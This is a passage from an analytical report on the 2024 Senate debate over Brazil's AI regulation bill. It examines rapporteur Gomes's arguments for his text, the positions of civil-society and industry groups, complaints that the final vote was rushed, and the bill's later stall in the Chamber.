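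On 29 November, the day after Gomes presented his new version, CDR published a statement whose title mentioned warnings about setbacks and threats as well as guarantees of rights. Paula Guedes, who represented CDR at the hearing on 3 December, said that the text contained the necessary minimum, including prohibited uses, impact assessments and a system of enforcement, but that it had lost substance with each new report, mainly because of lobbying by large technology companies and industry.

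Guedes disputed the premise of that lobbying. She argued that rules on AI need not stop innovation, because Brazilian companies kept innovating after the consumer code made them responsible for defective products. The comparison is a fair answer to the claim that any regulation prevents innovation, but it does not show whether a particular duty in this bill is worth its cost.

Data Privacy Brasil explicitly backed the 28 November report, despite the setback for workers. One of its directors, Bruno Bioni, had helped Gomes with the bill, so the group was not an outsider. The version it endorsed still had the platform entry, and in its note the group asked senators not to give in on that point. The note therefore does not amount to approval of what the committee passed two days later.

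Gomes named the CDR coalition among his supporters on 5 December, but on the day of the plenary vote Guedes still described the text as a minimum that the Chamber should improve.

### Their demands in the Chamber

In August 2025, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) sent the Chamber's AI committee a series of short briefings. It asked deputies to make the preliminary assessment mandatory again and to ban live facial recognition for public security. It added that the Senate had not said which risk level applied to the police exceptions or which governance rules the police would have to follow.

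The same briefing criticised Article 13, item I, for prohibiting certain systems only if they have a harmful purpose. CDR wanted to delete the words "with the purpose of" because intentions are hard to prove, and thought the law should be based on the damage a system does. The deletion would also affect the prohibition on systems for child sexual abuse material, which Gomes had put under that item in December 2024.

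Coalizão Direitos na Rede was trying to protect the Senate's work as well as change it. In *Rol de Direitos* (2025), it called the existence of the bill's list of rights non-negotiable. Data Privacy Brasil followed in September with its own submission, *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025).

CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, includes representatives of government, business, civil society and academia, so its support comes from a wider range of groups. In a public note, it backed AI regulation that centres on protecting people and contributes to economic and scientific development. In a 2026 technical note, it repeated a request for adequate time between the publication of the Chamber rapporteur's text and the final vote, so that different sectors could take part. ABES had made a similar complaint about the Senate's timetable.

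## How did Gomes defend the report?

Gomes presented his text as a workable compromise that Congress could correct later. He defended it most fully on 28 November 2024, when he read the second revision to the committee. He had made some of the same arguments in July, and he repeated them in December when senators accused the Senate of rushing.

### Too early or too late

In the November speech, transcribed by Senado Federal, Gomes said that Brazil faced the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can still steer it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Gomes put it more simply, saying that regulating too early can stifle innovation and regulating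 too late can allow irreparable harm.

The dilemma does not favour his text over any other, since people who wanted no law yet could cite its first half and people who wanted a stricter law could cite its second. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct is a better argument for parts of the report. Gomes kept the high-risk list open, let sector regulators adapt the rules, and required periodic studies of whether the law needs updating.

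The studies are a modest safeguard, because the SIA can only recommend changes, which Congress would still have to pass. Gomes seemed aware of this limit. He said in November that Congress needed a faster way to legislate on modern technology, with periodic revisions, and he repeated the point after the Senate vote.

Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-chair and a former science minister, thought the law would age badly for another reason. In Senado Federal's *21ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), the transcript of the 9 July meeting, he warned that its descriptions of high-risk AI would soon be obsolete and suggested checking whether each provision would still be true in ten years. An open list lets regulators add new uses, but Pontes was worried about the uses the law already named.

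Gomes also argued that delay was harmful. On 4 July he called the current situation the worst regulation there is, with a few people ruling over everyone and nobody under any obligation (Senado Federal's *20ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024)). He exaggerated, since the data protection law and the consumer code already applied to AI products. His argument about copyright was stronger. He said that creators had no effective right while the debate dragged on, and that any market for their work might come too late for anyone but their widows and heirs.

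### Uses, rights and regulators

Gomes said that the bill regulated uses of AI and not the technology itself, but he also insisted on a "resistant core" of guarantees, rights and protections. These aims are in some tension, because part of that core applies to every system. In the plenary, Gomes rejected an amendment to exempt companies' internal systems that do not interact with people. According to Senado Federal, he reasoned that any AI system is at least indirectly related to a human being, and that the bill already placed few duties on systems without risk. This is a sensible defence of light rules for everyone, but such rules apply regardless of how a system is used. The duties on general-purpose models raise a similar problem, which Courtney Lang had pointed out in September.

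Gomes was less firm about the core of rights than his wording suggested. In the November speech, he said that systems that could facilitate abuse would count as high-risk whatever anyone intended, and he partly accepted an amendment to protect children. On 5 December, according to Senado Federal, he listed the same amendment as rejected because of the existing ban on systems for producing child sexual abuse material. That ban depends on a system's purpose, so intention mattered again.

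Gomes argued that a central enforcement agency could add bureaucracy without guaranteeing that people's rights were protected. He preferred to build on the regulators Brazil already had. A health regulator, for example, would already know about medical equipment.

Magno Malta, who voted against the bill, doubted that existing regulators could enforce it, saying that Brazil's agencies already fail to carry out the supervision they exist for. Gomes had conceded part of this problem when he said that the ANPD, the coordinator, needed investment and restructuring, but funding the ANPD would not fix a weak sector regulator.

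He also told the committee in November that the private sector and civil society would participate in this model. A week later he refused to give employers' confederations seats in the SIA. Outside groups could still contribute through consultations and self-regulation, but they would have less influence than he had implied.

### Consensus and its critics

Gomes said that the consensus behind his text did not need to be unanimous, and should not be. He argued that when everyone thinks the same way, it is time to stop and reflect. In July, he had described an agreement as something that leaves each side satisfied on some points and a little annoyed on others.

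Gomes was right that most senators wanted some kind of law. Marcos Rogério, who negotiated for the Liberal Party, said on 9 July that everyone agreed on this and that the dispute was over how restrictive the law should be. Even Girão, who voted against the bill, thought Brazil needed a legal framework for AI.

The best evidence that Gomes also built support for his own text is Izalci Lucas's change of position. Izalci, a Liberal Party senator who led the parliamentary group on science and technology, said in July that the bill would greatly inhibit innovation. By 5 December he had thanked Gomes for accepting ten of his amendments and said that his concerns about innovation had been met. He still worried about retroactive copyright payments, but accepted the text as the best that could be achieved.

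Gomes was less patient with critics outside the Senate. In November, without naming anyone, he complained of a "syndrome of specialists in unprecedented subjects" and said people were taking radical positions on matters too new for anyone to have analysed.

The complaint is fair as a warning against overconfident predictions, including industry's forecasts of mass lawsuits. But it also applies to Gomes's own predictions, and he relied heavily on specialists to write the text. Some critics were describing things that had already happened, such as apps blocking drivers without explanation and police wrongly stopping a football fan after a facial recognition match.

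### The delay in July

On 4 July Gomes asked the committee to move forward at least on the points already agreed. He said that failing to do so would be stalling or a boycott, not negotiation. In the same speech he offered more time if senators needed it.

Five days later Viana cancelled the vote, and Gomes supported him. "No one here is in a hurry to make a mistake," he said. He also had a practical reason, because a text approved while still under attack would have gone into the parliamentary recess and then might have stalled in the Chamber. He added that the opposition and the government had each had an earlier chance to push the bill through, and that he had not wanted either to do so.

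Gomes was angrier about how some groups negotiated. He said the committee could not discuss ten points with an institution, meet nine of them, and then see it issue a statement criticising all the committee's work over the remaining one. He did not name the institution. Minutes earlier, Viana had used the same figures about a confederation that Izalci had cited, and Izalci had cited the CNI.

Neither senator listed the ten points, so the count is impossible to check. Even if it is right, it is weak evidence of whether the complaint was reasonable, because a company that wins nine changes of wording may still have good reason to oppose a bill over a tenth point about liability or copyright.

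Gomes also defended Laura Schertel Mendes, who had helped with the text, against personal attacks. Viana blamed some of the hostility on people who made money on social media by raising false alarms about censorship. Marcos Rogério objected to Viana calling this a circus, and said he had gone through the text line by line and found real problems.

### Was the final vote rushed?

It is hard to argue that Gomes rushed the whole bill, given the five-month pause, but the charge is stronger for the last changes. On 10 December Girão asked for one more debate before the vote and proposed eleven business organisations as speakers, including ABES, Brasscom and the CNI. His debate would have left out digital-rights groups and artists.

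Gomes replied that the institutions Girão named had been heard at least five times, and that there was no harm in hearing them again as the bill progressed. This answers the complaint that nobody had listened to industry, but it does not show that people had time to study a text that had changed the week before.

One speech that day suggests that some senators did not know what the bill contained. Gomes had recommended rejecting an amendment that would have guaranteed human review when automated systems punish or dismiss workers. Later in the debate, Senator Eliziane Gama denied that the Senate was acting in haste and praised the bill for requiring human review of changes that affect labour rights, the guarantee Gomes had refused.

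### A first step

Gomes answered most remaining objections by saying that the Senate vote was only a first step. He said the Chamber would improve the bill and send it back, giving senators another chance to discuss it.

ABES had rejected this reasoning on 2 December, saying the Senate should not pass a text with known flaws and leave the Chamber to fix them. Brazil's legislative procedure gives this objection some force, because the Senate could not later correct a flaw in the bill that the Chamber left alone. A Senate bill returns to the Senate only if the Chamber amends it, and senators can then accept or reject the Chamber's changes but cannot freely rewrite the rest.

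Gomes's side also has a reasonable case, since no text would have satisfied everyone and a second chamber exists partly to catch what the first missed. Rogério Carvalho, a Workers' Party senator, argued that no law in a new field is complete from the start.

Gomes himself had explained the main weakness of the argument in July, when he told the committee that about ten Senate proposals were stuck in the Chamber, including a bill on video-on-demand services that senators had approved unanimously. He said it was useless to send such proposals there without a minimum agreement on how the Chamber would handle them. In December he announced a deal among the Senate's parties, but no agreement with the Chamber on a timetable.

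The promise of a second round helped him get that deal. When he thanked the parties for withdrawing their demands for separate votes, he said the withdrawals would not harm the debate, since the bill would be back in the Senate in the first half of 2025. Damares Alves, a senator from the right-wing Republicanos party, accepted the loss of an amendment on children partly because the Chamber could still make adjustments. She was also counting on a separate bill to protect children online.

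The Chamber had still not voted in late November 2026, so Gomes's July warning proved more accurate than his December forecast. Senators gave up their amendments in exchange for a second debate that has not taken place, though the delay is not Gomes's fault.

After the vote, Gomes said he respected the criticism and hoped that, before the text returned, he could win over the three or four senators who had opposed it. He promised that "strong work" to persuade people would begin the next day. His public statements from 2025 and 2026 about the Chamber's handling of the bill are hard to find, so it is unclear whether he still defends every part of the text or what he thinks of the delay.

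### Who supported him?

On 5 December Gomes thanked organisations that he said had supported his work and the published text. He named the bank federation Febraban, the health confederation CNSaúde, the industry federation Fiesp, the cultural and broadcasting sectors, the CDR coalition and the CNI.

Artists' support is the easiest to confirm. Besides the letter that Randolfe Rodrigues presented to the committee, singers and actors came to the plenary on 10 December to watch the vote. They were mainly defending the copyright chapter, so their support is little evidence that they backed the rest of the bill.

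Gomes had grounds to call CDR a supporter, because it wanted the Senate to pass the bill. But the label was misleading about CDR's view of the text. CDR had already criticised the November version, and Gomes had since weakened the rules on platforms against the wishes of one of its members.

Gomes was more careful with the CNI, saying only that it had indicated convergence with the text and made recommendations. This wording fits an organisation that was still negotiating and that resumed criticising the bill in 2025.

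The evidence that Febraban, CNSaúde and Fiesp supported Gomes comes mostly from Gomes himself. The banks at least had a plausible reason to support him, because he confirmed in his July revision that systems for assessing how much debt a person can take on were no longer on the high-risk list, although Idec had wanted stricter treatment of credit scoring. That month he also said that talks with the health sector had led to a new agreement on its risks.

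A separate, longer list from 28 November thanked bodies that had contributed to the text, including Brasscom, Idec and Conselho Digital. These bodies did not necessarily agree with the text. Five days later, Brasscom published its joint note against the copyright rules.

### Does criticism from both sides show balance?

Gomes came close to treating criticism from both sides as a sign that his report was balanced. Such criticism is better evidence of compromise than of balance. Industry and civil society both criticised his preliminary text in May 2024, and both were still criticising the bill in December. If criticism from both sides proved balance, every version would have been balanced, and there would have been little reason to keep revising the bill.

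The two sides also often objected to different things. A concession to companies on the preliminary assessment hurts different people from those who gain on copyright, so the creators' win does not make that concession fair.

Rogério Carvalho told the committee that senators had to speak for people who had no voice in the talks, and he thought Gomes had done so. Gomes's handling of workers' protections makes that view harder to defend. In July he joked that Senator Fabiano Contarato, who had proposed such protections, wanted to hold a constituent assembly inside the AI report. Gomes acknowledged that AI would force Brazil to rethink labour relations, but in December he left the subject to the executive and to later laws.
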